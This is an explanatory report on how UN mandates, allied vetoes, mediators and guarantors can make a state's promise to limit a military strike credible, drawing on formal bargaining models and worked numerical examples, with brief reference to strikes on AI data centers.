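# Third parties and promises of limited force: UN mandates, allied vetoes, mediators and guarantors

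## What a promise of limited force is, and what an outsider can add to it

A government that uses force against another state often has a narrow purpose, such as wrecking one weapons plant, and says that it will stop there. It says so largely to keep the other side from retaliating with full force. Whether the promise works depends on the government under attack, which has good reason to doubt it. It may also depend on an outsider: the UN Security Council, an ally whose consent the attacker needs, a neutral government that carries messages, or a state that offers to guarantee the outcome. In this report, the striking state is the government that makes the promise, and the target is the government that must decide whether to believe it.

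The target of a strike has to decide how to respond before it can know whether the attacker will keep a promise to stop. Suppose a state bombs the target's uranium enrichment plant and announces that it wanted to destroy only the plant. If that is true, a target that holds back loses a plant, while one that retaliates in full ends up in a war. If it is false, holding back gives the attacker time to destroy the missiles and command posts the target could have used to retaliate.

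A little arithmetic shows how much belief the target needs. Write $S$ for the cost of restraint if the striking state really stops, $D$ for the cost of restraint if it goes on, and $R$ for the cost of retaliating at once, with $S < R < D$. (To keep things simple, $R$ is the same whatever the striking state wants.) If $q$ is the probability that the striking state will stop, restraint is the cheaper choice when

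$$qS + (1-q)D < R, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{D-R}{D-S}.$$

With invented losses of 10, 100 and 40 for $S$, $D$ and $R$, the target should hold back only if it thinks the chance that the other side will stop is above two in three. If retaliating would instead lead to a loss of 70, that threshold falls to one in three. The target can therefore have good reason to hold back without being certain that the promise will be kept. In *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) likewise describes giving in to a threat as a gamble, and finds that targets accept worse odds as the punishment for defiance grows.

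The question now arises for artificial intelligence because some strategists have proposed that states sabotage or bomb a rival's data centers to hold back a dangerous program. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, urges the United States to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from building AI that matches people at most tasks. Data centers are already targets in war. *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes Iranian drone strikes on Amazon sites in the Gulf in March 2026 and Ukrainian strikes on three sites of the Russian company Yandex that October.

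### Limited aims and assurances

A state that uses force has limited aims when it does not seek to overthrow the target's regime, take its territory or bring about its general military defeat. The definition depends on the state's goals, however much force it uses. It follows the British naval theorist Julian Corbett, who used "unlimited war" for wars to overthrow the enemy government and "limited war" for wars with lesser aims. An essay in War on the Rocks defends Corbett's usage, arguing that the political objective gives a fixed point for analyzing any war, while the weapons and forces used do not.

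Other writers define limited war more loosely. Rowe, in *Limited War*, counts a war as limited if a state confines the fighting to a certain territory, leaves some of its weapons unused, or intends to destroy only one type of military infrastructure, such as radar installations. These limits are attractive because the target can see them, but they are poor evidence of the attacker's aims. A state will hit the radars on the way in whether it wants to bomb one factory and leave or is preparing for an invasion.

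An assurance is a promise to withhold or stop force, usually on a condition. Pauly gives the basic form as "If you comply, I will not carry out my threat." The condition may also be that the target does not retaliate. An assurance differs from a bribe because it offers the target only relief from harm that the striking state itself controls. It also differs from a declaration of peaceful intent, because the striking state wants the target to believe that it will certainly be hurt if it breaks the condition and certainly be spared if it meets it. Strengthening one of these beliefs tends to weaken the other, which Pauly calls the assurance dilemma.

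Every coercive threat contains an assurance, spoken or not, that the target will be spared if it complies. "Stop or I'll shoot" is useless if the listener expects to be shot either way. The assurance is easier to believe before any shooting starts, because a state that is trying to deter only has to keep doing nothing, while a state whose aircraft are already overhead has to promise to change what it is doing.

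Coercion can fail even when the target believes the assurance. If the striking state demands that the target's leaders give up power, they may refuse even though they fully trust it to stop once they are gone. The obstacle is then the demand itself, which an outsider cannot remove by vouching for the striking state's promise.

### Hidden aims and changed aims

A target can disbelieve an assurance because it thinks the striking state is lying, or because it thinks the state is telling the truth now but will act differently later.

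A target may fear that a promise of limited force is a lie because it cannot see the other state's aims. A state with wide aims has reason to describe them as narrow, since a target that believes it will keep its missiles in their shelters for a few more days. States with narrow aims and states with wide ones therefore make the same announcement, and the target cannot tell them apart from the words alone. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. Pauly lists reasons why a state might threaten and promise in bad faith. Diplomacy can cover a mobilization and shift the blame for a war already decided on. A target that has made concessions is weaker and so more tempting to attack. Some governments also want to punish one enemy as a warning to others.

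The fear of a later change rests on what political scientists call a commitment problem. A promise may be sincere when made, but its maker will later gain by breaking it and nothing prevents that. For example, a builder might ask a homeowner for the full price in advance and intend to finish the job. Once the builder is paid, though, better-paid work may turn up elsewhere, and the homeowner will have nothing left to withhold. A homeowner who foresees this won't pay, so a deal that both of them wanted falls through.

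Force creates the same temptation. Suppose a state wants to strike only an enrichment plant, because other targets aren't worth the risk of flying through intact air defenses. After a week of bombing, the air defenses are gone, and the state can attack those other targets at little risk. The war can then widen even if the state was honest about its original aim. In Fearon's strict version of the commitment problem, each side knows the other's motives perfectly, and only the opportunity to act on them changes.

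Real governments add further ways for a sincere promise to fail, several of which Pauly describes:

- The striking state may learn something from the target's own compliance, for instance that the program it bombed was larger than it had thought, and decide that it asked for too little.
- An election may replace the leader who gave the promise, or a legislature may refuse to lift sanctions that the leader agreed to lift.
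- A partner that wants more than the agreed aim, a *spoiler*, may keep attacking after the target has complied.
- The two states usually have several quarrels at once, and a target that gives way on one may suffer the same punishment over another.

In each of these cases, the striking state could not have settled the matter by opening all its files to the target at the outset, because the files would not have contained the answer. Pauly remarks that coercers do not always know their own future preferences.

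The remedies therefore differ. If the striking state may be hiding its aims, the target needs evidence that a liar would find hard to fake. Evidence about today's intentions doesn't help if those intentions later change, so something has to alter what the state will be able to do, or will gain by doing, next month. Similarly, good references show the homeowner that the builder is honest, but only payment in stages discourages the builder from leaving for the job across town.

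Of the two remedies, only a real restriction addresses both fears, because a striking state that cannot go on attacking will stop whether or not it was lying. Information addresses only the fear of a lie. Restrictions can also provide information. A state that plans a wider war has more to lose by accepting limits on its forces, so its readiness to accept them is some evidence of what it wants.

The fears also differ in timing. Pauly distinguishes a coercer that breaks its word at once from one that honors a bargain at first but abandons it years later, and argues that targets give priority to the immediate danger. If they expect the bombing to continue regardless, a ten-year guarantee is useless to them, but a target that feels safe for now may accept a settlement it half expects to lapse. In a long conflict, the fear of changed aims probably matters more than the fear of a lie. Powell (2006)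 argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that missing information is often a poor explanation for prolonged fighting.

### What a third party can do

Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without "an effective sheriff", they may still fail to keep the peace. They will keep meeting for years, which would usually let each punish the other for cheating, but here the first betrayal may kill the victim.

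States have no central authority to enforce their promises. Some outsiders have partial powers, and each of those powers affects a different part of the target's calculation.

An outsider can give the target information about the striking state's aims. This changes the target's estimate of $q$, the chance that the striking state will stop, but not the striking state's own incentives. To be useful, the outsider must know something the target does not and have a reason to tell the truth about it. These requirements tend to conflict, because a close ally may have seen the war plans but usually shares the striking state's interests, while a neutral government has less motive to deceive but often knows only what the striking state has chosen to tell it.

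An outsider can also restrict the striking state's means by refusing it bases, overflight, munitions, money or votes. The target then has less need to judge anyone's sincerity, but it must judge how much the striking state depends on the outsider. A state that can continue the campaign from its own territory with its own stocks is hardly restricted.

Finally, an outsider can penalize a breach. It might impose sanctions, defend the target, or hold money that the striking state forfeits if it attacks again. The striking state can still go on, but the penalty makes that less attractive, which raises the true value of $q$. Compensating the target instead lowers $D$, the target's loss from having trusted wrongly. If compensation reduces $D$ from 100 to 70 in the example above, the target needs to think the promise has only an even chance of being kept, rather than a two in three chance. But the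 outsider has now made a promise of its own, which creates a second commitment problem. Punishing a powerful state will hurt the outsider too, so the target has to judge whether the outsider will still want to do it when the time comes.

Four kinds of third party bring these powers in different mixtures.

| Third party | Information about aims | Restriction of means | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
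| Mandating body: authorizes force for a stated purpose, as the Security Council does | Votes by governments with differing interests | Legal limits in the text of the mandate | Loss of legal cover, and of partners who need that cover |
| Ally with a veto: controls something the operation needs | Consent by a government that may have seen the plans | Strong, if the striking state cannot replace the bases, forces or votes | Withdrawal from the operation |
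| Intermediary: carries messages or hosts talks, with no promise to enforce the result | Its main contribution: private questions and answers, and its own judgment of them | None | At most, public blame |
| Guarantor: undertakes to act against a breach or compensate for it | Some, since few states would stake much on a promise they thought false | Possible, if it places its own forces or inspectors in the way | Its main contribution |

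One government can play several of these roles. An ally that lends its airfields gives the target information by agreeing to lend them, limits the campaign by setting conditions on their use, and can punish a breach by closing them. A neutral host that also holds disputed funds in its own banks is to that extent a guarantor, even if it doesn't call itself one. The roles can conflict, however. An intermediary is useful because both sides will talk to it, and a side may refuse to talk to a government that has promised to punish it.

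The target must also check which parties the outsider can influence. An ally that can restrain the striking state may not be able to restrain a spoiler fighting alongside that state.

### How the Security Council authorizes force

The Security Council is the only body in the table with the legal power to permit force worldwide, and its procedure determines how much a target can learn from a mandate. Under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It can then order measures without armed force, such as cutting trade, communications or diplomatic relations (Article 41). It may turn to action by air, sea or land if it considers that such measures would be inadequate or have proved inadequate (Article 42), so it does not have to try sanctions first.

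The drafters of the Charter expected members to make troops available to the Council through special agreements. *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, the UN's guide to Council practice, records that members never concluded any. The Council therefore authorizes a peacekeeping operation, a multinational force or a regional organization to fight. When it authorizes a group of states, those states run the campaign and decide, at least at first, what the mandate allows and when they have fulfilled it.

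The Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The United Nations' *Voting System* page explains that a decision of this kind needs nine votes in favor and no vote against from a permanent member. Even if all five permanent members vote in favor, they need the votes of four of the ten elected members, so seven elected members can block an authorization by withholding their support.

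A permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution. *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws 2020) shows that the Council has let resolutions pass over such abstentions since 1946, although the Charter's call for the "concurring votes of the permanent members" could be read to require yes votes from all of them. The International Court of Justice accepted the practice in 1971, reasoning that a permanent member that wants to stop a resolution has only to vote no. In 1973 the Council adopted a resolution on a Middle East peace conference without a yes vote from any permanent member. A target that uses the vote as evidence about the striking state's aims should therefore check how each member voted, because a rival of that state that abstains has declined to block the resolution without recording the support that a yes vote would.

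The voting rule also makes it harder to rein in an operation later. The Charter obliges a party to a dispute to abstain only on decisions about peaceful settlement, so a permanent member may vote on its own authorization to use force. It can then preserve that authorization by vetoing any resolution to narrow or cancel it, unless the Council wrote an end date into the original text. A state might also use force without going to the Council at all. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense against an armed attack until the Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace, and requires only that the state immediately report what it has done. A permanent member that claims self-defense can begin a campaign without putting its aims to a vote, and can then veto any resolution that orders it to stop.

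## Formal models of information: when an outsider's approval or word reveals true aims

The target of a strike can learn about the striking state's aims from a Security Council vote only if the members would have voted differently on a wider war. Likewise, the target learns nothing from a mediator's assurance that the bombing will stop if the mediator would have said so either way. Political scientists have built formal models of when outsiders' votes and assurances are informative. The models reach different conclusions about whether a neutral, hostile or friendly outsider is most believable, largely because they cover different messages and different listeners.

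### Why a diverse council is informative

The United States can usually bomb a weaker country without the Security Council's help, and asking for approval takes time and limits its freedom of action. Thompson (2006), in *Coercion Through IOs*, argues that powerful states accept the delay and the limits because doing so gives other governments and their citizens information that the states' own statements could not.

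The argument draws on research on the US Congress, whose members rely on committees to learn what a bill would do. In models of that system, a committee is most informative when its members disagree with one another and its middle member thinks much like the chamber's middle member. A committee made up entirely of farm-state politicians would back almost any farm subsidy, so other members learn little from its backing.

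A "coalition of the willing" resembles the farm committee because most of the states that join it already favored the war. But the Council's members come from different regions and have conflicting interests, so a state with sweeping aims will probably have to narrow them or fail to win approval. Approval from a regional organization, whose members tend to think alike, is easier to get and less informative.

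Thompson describes two audiences that learn in different ways from a state's decision to seek the Security Council's approval for war. Foreign leaders understand a war's likely effects but don't know what the attacking state ultimately wants. They can judge its aims by the constraints it is willing to accept. A state that goes to the Council has to present goals that others can support, bargain over the text, wait for a vote, and then act while unfriendly governments watch. A state with wide aims would find these constraints harder to accept. Foreign publics know much less about the dispute and have little reason to study it, so they use the Council's endorsement as a shortcut. In a January 2003 survey, two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons.

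Both of these audiences are bystanders. The signal Thompson describes reassures them that the striking state means them no harm, but the target wants to know what that state plans to do to it. The Council's members might be content to see an unpopular government fall as long as the war did not spread. In the Gulf War of 1990–91 the two concerns happened to overlap, because the Arab governments whose support Washington wanted also opposed toppling Saddam Hussein. A target without such neighbors should be less reassured by a Council vote.

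Approval can also make a target hold back without changing its beliefs. If a UN vote brings the striking state new partners, retaliation becomes costlier for the target. In the earlier example, raising that cost from 40 to 50 lowers how likely the target must think it is that the striking state will stop, from about 0.67 to about 0.56, before it holds back. A target that puts the chance at 0.6 should then hold back, although it trusts the promise no more than before. So a historian who finds that a target held back after a UN vote can't conclude that it believed the promise.

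### The Council as a pact among major powers

Erik Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force*, explains differently why governments care about the vote. He argues that they want political reassurance about a war's consequences and do not expect an independent judgment of whether it is right. In his account, the Council works as a pact in which the major powers settle which uses of force they will tolerate, particularly by the United States. Approval signals that the war will not set those powers against one another, while a refusal marks a limit that other states may join in defending.

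This is worse news for the target. It learns that China and Russia will stand aside, which makes rescue less likely, but little about when the bombing will end. If none of the major powers cares much about the target, they might tolerate a war to overthrow its government as readily as a strike on one factory.

The two accounts also imply different readings of the same vote. If Thompson is right, yes votes from elected members with varied interests add a good deal of information. If Voeten is right, the consent of the permanent members matters most, and an abstention by the striking state's main rival may be almost as good as a yes. Bargaining before a vote is consistent with both accounts. Thompson reports that Secretary of State James Baker spent much of November 1990 offering concessions and side payments for votes, and counts this effort among the sacrifices that made American intentions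 believable. But when a government sells its vote, the target learns only how much the buyer valued it.

### How much one vote is worth

In *Securing Approval* (2011), Terrence Chapman argues that approval is most persuasive when the members whose votes decide the outcome are usually reluctant to support force, and that refusal is most persuasive when they are usually willing. Randall Calvert had reached a similar result in a 1985 model of political advice. In Kydd's summary of that model in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), advice that goes against an adviser's known bias is highly informative. Chapman focuses mainly on what citizens learn about their own leader's plans for war, but a target can reason the same way.

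Suppose the target starts out thinking that the chance that the striking state's aims are limited is 0.6. Write $a_L$ for the probability that a given Council member approves an operation with limited aims, and $a_E$ for the probability that it approves one with expansive aims. By Bayes' rule, the target's belief after that member approves should be

$$P(\text{limited} \mid \text{approval}) = \frac{0.6\,a_L}{0.6\,a_L + 0.4\,a_E}.$$

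The table applies the rule to three imaginary members. The hard-liner is one that opposes nearly every use of force.

| Member | Approves limited aims | Approves expansive aims | Belief after approval | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 80% | 10% | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Friendly | 95% | 85% | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Hard-liner | 20% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.55 |

If the target needs a chance above two in three that the striking state's aims are limited, the skeptic's approval is enough to make restraint the better choice, and the friend's is not. The hard-liner's approval would be even more convincing, but it rarely comes, and its refusal is weak evidence because it refuses most limited operations too. The skeptic is the most useful of the three because its vote depends so heavily on the striking state's aims. An outsider's general dislike of force does not ensure that its vote will depend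 on those aims.

Side payments make approval weaker evidence. If money or favors raise the skeptic's approval rate for expansive operations from 10 to 40 percent, its approval raises the target's belief only to 0.75. Counting votes can also mislead. Approvals from two skeptics who judged independently would raise the belief to about 0.99, but governments on the Council watch one another and trade votes, so the second approval may add almost nothing.

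Asking for a vote can also backfire on a state whose aims really are limited. Suppose retaliation would do the target so much harm that it will hold back if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that the striking state's aims are limited. If it already puts that chance at 0.6, it will hold back without a vote. Approval would not change its decision, but the skeptic refuses one limited operation in five, and a refusal would lower the target's estimate to 0.25 and lead it to retaliate. So the striking state has most to gain from a skeptical judge when the target does not yet believe its aims are limited. Asking is some evidence of limited aims, since a state with expansive aims expects a refusal nine times in ten. That evidence is weaker if the target suspects that the striking state will go ahead whatever the answer.

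### Mediators who want peace above all

An intermediary, which this literature calls a mediator, has no vote and can only talk. Economists call this "cheap talk" because sending a message requires no sacrifice, so a liar can send it as easily as an honest person. In Kydd's model, nobody should believe a neutral mediator, although many diplomats and scholars assume that a mediator has to be neutral for people to listen.

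In the model, one state holds most of a disputed prize and is content to keep what it has. It must decide how much to offer its opponent without knowing whether the opponent is willing to fight for more. A mediator with some private information about the opponent advises the first state. If the mediator warns that the opponent will probably fight, the first state offers more and war becomes less likely. A report that the opponent is probably bluffing has the opposite effect. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war will therefore always give the warning, even when the private information points to a bluff. The first state can work this out, so it ignores the advice.

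The mediator has a strong temptation to lie. In Kydd's illustrations, the first state holds 60 percent of the prize and the mediator's information is right 60 percent of the time. If that information suggests the opponent is bluffing, then by Kydd's formulas an honest report leads the first state to offer half the prize, with a 20 percent risk of war. A false warning raises the offer to 58 percent and cuts the risk to about 3 percent.

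A mediator's warnings are credible only if the mediator shares the listener's dislike of needless concessions, because only then does the mediator have a reason to admit that the opponent is bluffing. With the same parameter values, and if war would harm both equally, the mediator must care about the prize between about 0.8 and 1.4 times as much as the listener does. Below that range, the mediator exaggerates the danger to secure peace, and above it, the mediator plays the danger down to prevent a concession.

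Kydd illustrates the argument with two cases. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Galtieri did not believe it, and Haig later admitted that he had sympathized with the British. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade during NATO's bombing campaign, and the Russians told Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Milošević then accepted NATO's terms. Kydd explains this by Serbia's trust in Russia as a friend. Andrew Stigler had already argued that by then Russia no longer shared Milošević's preferences and that the invasion threat was unimportant. If Stigler is right, only the Falklands case still supports the model, and Galtieri could have had other reasons for doubting that Britain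 would fight.

### Vouching that the other side will stop

Haig and Chernomyrdin both carried warnings that force was coming. The target of a limited strike needs to hear instead that force will stop if the target holds back. Kydd turned to this kind of message in a second model. In the draft version, *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005), two parties choose simultaneously whether to cooperate. A party is trustworthy if it prefers cooperating to taking advantage of the other, and untrustworthy otherwise. The mediator knows something about each party's past conduct and tells each privately whether the other is likely to be trustworthy.

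The mediator is now tempted to be too reassuring. A simplified version with invented numbers, in which only the target needs reassurance, shows why. Suppose the target will hold back only if the mediator vouches for the striking state, and the mediator privately believes there is a 30 percent chance that the striking state will stop. The mediator gains 10 if the peace holds and nothing if the target retaliates at once.

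If the mediator doesn't mind the target being tricked, vouching has a positive expected value of $0.3 \times 10 = 3$. This mediator vouches for everyone, so the target learns nothing. Suppose instead that the mediator would lose 10 if the striking state took advantage of the target's restraint. Vouching is then worth $3 - 0.7 \times 10 = -4$, so the mediator keeps quiet. If its private estimate had been 80 percent, vouching would have been worth $8 - 2 = 6$. The target can learn from whether this mediator vouches, because that depends on what the mediator knows.

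Kydd calls such a mediator exploitation averse, meaning it would rather see no deal than see one side cheat the other. A strong fear of war can outweigh this aversion. If the mediator in the example valued peace at 30, it would gain by vouching even at 30 percent odds ($9 - 7 = 2$). By this logic, Oman, which faces Iran across the Strait of Hormuz, should find it harder than distant Switzerland to vouch convincingly for a promise to stop bombing Iran. In the published article, Kydd (2006) states the requirements in terms of the dispute itself. The mediator must care about the issue, prefer a moderate outcome, and not stand to lose too much from conflict. A mediator that wants a compromise has reason to dislike cheating by either side, since cheating makes a total victory more likely.

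The two models are closer than they look, even though the mediator should be biased in the first and not in the second. In the second model, a mediator that favors one party can still be honest with that party about the other, because it doesn't want its friend to be cheated. But it can't reassure the other party. A target that wonders whether the bombing will stop should therefore give most weight to a mediator that would mind seeing it deceived, such as one of its own friends. If the striking state also wants assurance that the target won't use a pause to prepare a counterattack, the two sides need a mediator that would object to cheating by either of them, or a separate mediator each.

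Other models support impartiality. Rauchhaus (2006), *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, finds that both its model and the historical data favor impartial mediators. Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions. As Kydd points out, Rauchhaus calls a mediator neutral if its preferred outcome lies between the two settlements on offer, while the neutral mediator in Kydd's first model doesn't care about the outcome. A government that wants a compromise is neutral by Rauchhaus's definition but still has a stake in the result. Salamanca (2023), *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, treats the question as one of designing a mediation process, and finds that the design depends on how sharply the parties' interests conflict and how tempted they are to misrepresent what they know.

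#### Reputation

A mediator who expects to work again has another reason to be honest. In a repeated version of the second model, the parties never again hire a mediator who has vouched for someone who then cheated. The mediator in the earlier example gains 10 from peace and doesn't care whether the target is tricked. Vouching for a party with a 30 percent chance of keeping its word brings that mediator an expected gain of 3 and a 70 percent chance of losing all future work. The mediator does better by being honest if that future work is worth more than about 4.3, less than half the value of one successful peace. Kydd finds that concern for future work can also overcome a limited bias, but not a large one.

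The protection is weakest in the most dangerous wars. If peace were worth 100 to this mediator, its future work would have to be worth about 43 to keep it honest. Kydd makes a similar point about President Clinton's mediation between Israelis and Palestinians at Camp David in 2000, when a settlement would have brought an enormous reward and Clinton was unlikely to get another such chance. UN officials, or the Scandinavian governments that specialize in mediation, have more to lose from a false assurance. The rule also punishes honest mistakes but never needless warnings, so a mediator concerned mostly with its record may decline to vouch for a promise that the striking state would have kept.

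#### Where the mediator's knowledge comes from

Even an honest mediator needs a way to learn the striking state's aims. A state that would bluff to its enemy has every reason to tell the same story to a mediator who will pass it on, so adding a go-between does not remove the problem. Kydd notes that mediators can learn from research, from talking to others, or, for countries such as the United States and Russia, from their own intelligence services. Haig could judge British resolve because of his long association with British officials, but that association had also made him partial to Britain. The target would trust the word of its own friends, but the striking state seldom includes them in its planning.

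### Allies who speak up

An ally of the striking state may know its plans, and may have to join the war if it spreads. Trager (2015), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, models what such an ally can convey by words alone. In the model, a weaker protégé makes demands on an adversary, and a powerful state can promise to fight alongside the protégé. The promise emboldens the protégé to demand more. The adversary may then refuse and war may follow, forcing the powerful state to fight or abandon its protégé. A state that would not fight has reason not to make a promise that could force this choice, so the adversary can believe the promise. Trager gives American support for Israel against Iran as an example.

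The mechanism works only if the adversary's reaction is uncertain enough. In one of Trager's illustrations, the protégé already holds 70 percent of what is in dispute and would have a 75 percent chance of winning a war with its ally's help. Suppose its chance of winning alone would be 40 percent. Trager's conditions then imply that the promise is informative only if the probability that the adversary is willing to fight is between about 50 and 67 percent. Below that range, even a bluffing ally would promise support, expecting the adversary to give in. Above it, even a sincere ally would keep quiet to avoid the war.

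This is a problem for anyone hoping to use an ally's words to calm a target. In Trager's model, if believing a promise of support would lead the others to act in ways that make war less likely, the promise conveys nothing, because an insincere ally would make it too. The ally also cannot convince the others that it will defend the protégé only if the protégé leaves the status quo alone and is attacked. An ally of the striking state might want to send a similar conditional message, such as "We will back this one strike, and nothing more." Trager's result does not strictly cover that case, because every war in the model ends in total victory for one side, and a limited strike by definition does not.

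A refusal of support is easier to believe, because an ally willing to fight would lose the chance of a better bargain by pretending to be unwilling. In the equilibrium where words carry information, an unwilling ally says so, the protégé drops its demand, and the adversary can rely on the ally's statement. So if the striking state needs help to widen the war, its ally can reassure the target more by declining to join a wider campaign than by praising the striking state's restraint.

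### Aims that change after the message

All of these models concern what the striking state wants at the time the members vote or the mediator speaks. Trager states that the messages in the model reveal preferences and do not alter them. Thompson regards commitment problems as less relevant within a single episode of coercion, and concedes that international organizations typically cannot keep a powerful state from changing course, citing the American decision to abandon the UN route before invading Iraq in 2003. But a single episode can last for weeks, long enough for a striking state to destroy the air defenses that had given it a reason to stop.

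Kydd builds some of this uncertainty into the model of trust. A party's gain from cheating has one component that reflects its lasting character and another that is new with each issue. The mediator can infer something about the party's character from its past behavior, but nothing about the component specific to the next issue.

Even a modest chance that the striking state will later widen its aims can cancel the benefit of a very informative vote. In the example, after the skeptical member approved, the target put the chance that the striking state's aims were limited at 0.92. Suppose that a state with limited aims has a 30 percent chance of widening them once the air defenses are gone. The chance that the bombing will stop is then about 0.65, and a target that needs a chance above two in three to hold back should retaliate despite the vote.

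## Formal models of commitment: when a guarantee or a veto makes stopping the better choice

Votes and assurances can reveal what a striking state wants today, but they can't hold it to its promise once the bombing has made further attacks easier. An outsider can do that only by changing what the state would gain or lose by continuing, either by threatening a penalty or withholding something the campaign needs.

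### Why sincerity is not enough

Fearon models two states that bargain repeatedly over a prize while one grows stronger. Neither has private information, and both would like to avoid a war. The rising state would promise to keep its later demands modest to avoid being attacked while it is still weak. But once it is strong it will demand more, and "without some third party capable of guaranteeing agreements" nothing can make it keep the promise. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight at once.

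In a limited strike the target is the declining state, because each night of bombing weakens its defenses. Powell's version of the model gives a threshold for how much weakening it should tolerate. Write $p$ for the striking state's chance of winning a full-scale war now, $\Delta$ for the amount by which that chance will rise if the target holds back, and $d$ for the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy. A target that fights now can expect $(1-p)(1-d)$. If it waits, the striking state will demand as much as it could then expect to win by war, $(p+\Delta)(1-d)$, and the target keeps the rest. For a target that cares mainly about the long run, fighting now is better when

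$$(1-p)(1-d) > 1-(p+\Delta)(1-d), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \Delta > \frac{d}{1-d}.$$

Suppose the striking state would have an even chance in a full-scale war, which would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting now is worth 0.40 to the target. If restraint would raise the striking state's chance to 80 percent, the target would end up with only 0.36 and should fight. If the chance would rise only to 70 percent, restraint leaves 0.44 and the target should wait. (War in this model ends in total victory for one side, so the arithmetic suits a target that fears for its survival better than one that fears losing a second factory.)

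In this example, the target loses after the shift because it has to accept worse terms from a stronger opponent, not because it is bombed. Fearon stresses that a declining state fears this kind of peace more than a later attack. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use the advantage to press for more. So a guarantee that covers only renewed bombing may not be enough. The target also needs some protection against new demands that the striking state backs with the threat of bombing.

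The speed of the shift also matters. Powell recounts a later result of Fearon's in which the two sides never fight if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, and the weaker side gives way step by step. War breaks out if power jumps, for instance when a state gives up a mountain pass, though in Powell's version war is certain only if the jump is at least $d/(1-d)$. Even a target that believes no promises may therefore tolerate a slow campaign when it would have resisted a fast one that ended in the same place.

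An outsider can make restraint safer by keeping the campaign away from the target's air defenses or by replacing those defenses afterwards. The striking state might welcome this. Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by giving up some of its new strength if doing so removes the other side's reason to attack.

The same logic often explains why the strike happened. The striking state fears what the target will demand once its weapons program succeeds, and the target cannot bind itself to demand nothing. Strikes that only delay the program leave this motive in place, and it grows again as the program recovers. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligent AI.

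### How large the penalty must be

A guarantor adds a possible penalty to the striking state's calculation. Write $G$ for what the striking state would gain by continuing after the target has held back, $C$ for its own cost of continuing, $F$ for the penalty and $e$ for the probability that the guarantor imposes it. The striking state stops if

$$C + eF \geq G, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad e \geq \frac{G-C}{F}.$$

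If continuing gains the actor 10 and costs the actor 3, a penalty of 20 must be at least 35 percent likely for stopping to be at least as good a choice. A penalty smaller than 7 would not be enough even if it were certain.

The required probability changes as the campaign goes on. If the first week of bombing destroys the air defenses and cuts the cost of continuing from 3 to 1, it rises to 45 percent. If the striking state also discovers that the program is larger than it thought and raises its estimate of the gain to 15, the required probability rises to 70 percent. A guarantee that was adequate on the first day can be far too weak by the tenth, so the parties need to make it strong enough for the point when continuing is most tempting.

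The target has a harder problem, because it doesn't know how much the striking state would gain by continuing. Suppose it thinks that gains of 5, 10, 15 and 20 are equally likely. If the striking state's own cost is 3 and it faces a 35 percent chance of a penalty of 20, it stops in the first two cases, so the chance that it stops is one in two. In the first example of this kind, the target needed that chance to be above two in three. To meet that threshold, the penalty must be 60 percent likely, which also deters a state that would gain 15.

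A guarantee's deterrent effect depends on how likely the striking state thinks the guarantor is to act. A target that trusts its guarantor more than the striking state does will hold back and be attacked anyway.

A smaller penalty can deter as much as a larger one if it is more likely to be imposed. For example, a penalty of 10 that is 70 percent likely deters exactly as much as a penalty of 20 that is 35 percent likely. Large penalties are usually more burdensome to impose, so a threat to go to war with the striking state may deter less than a threat to give the target some money that the guarantor already holds.

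### When the guarantor will act

The guarantor must also lose more by standing aside than by enforcing. If it would lose 12 by fighting the striking state and 8 by breaking its word, it will stand aside, and a striking state that knows this can ignore the guarantee. If enforcing only means releasing money from a bank account, the guarantor might lose 1, and the same loss of 8 for breaking its word is then more than enough to make it enforce. The probability $e$ represents the striking state's uncertainty about which loss is larger.

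The best-known theory of such guarantees, from Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), concerns civil wars. After a war between states, both sides can go home, keep their armies and resist if the other cheats. But the parties to a civil war have to merge into one country and eventually disband their separate forces, and whoever disarms first may not survive a betrayal. Even if both sides want peace and have settled every issue, neither dares to carry out the deal. An outsider can solve this problem by ensuring that neither side gains more from cheating than from complying, and Walter finds that talks without such a guarantor usually failed.

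Walter remarks that even a disarmament plan that is 95 percent free of risk may not satisfy people who face annihilation. If $S = 10$ and $R = 40$ as before, but the loss from trusting wrongly is 1,000, the restraint formula implies that the target should hold back only if it thinks the promise is at least about 97 percent likely to be kept, so 95 percent would not be enough.

Walter argues that a guarantee is credible only if the outsider has its own interest in the outcome, such as an alliance or investments, and enough force to punish whichever side cheats. The outsider must also show its resolve, for example by stationing troops where an attack would hit them or by getting approval at home in advance. A guarantor with such an interest loses more by standing aside. Stationing troops in the way increases that loss, and advance approval removes one excuse for delay. Walter adds that no guarantee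 will end a war that the combatants would rather continue.

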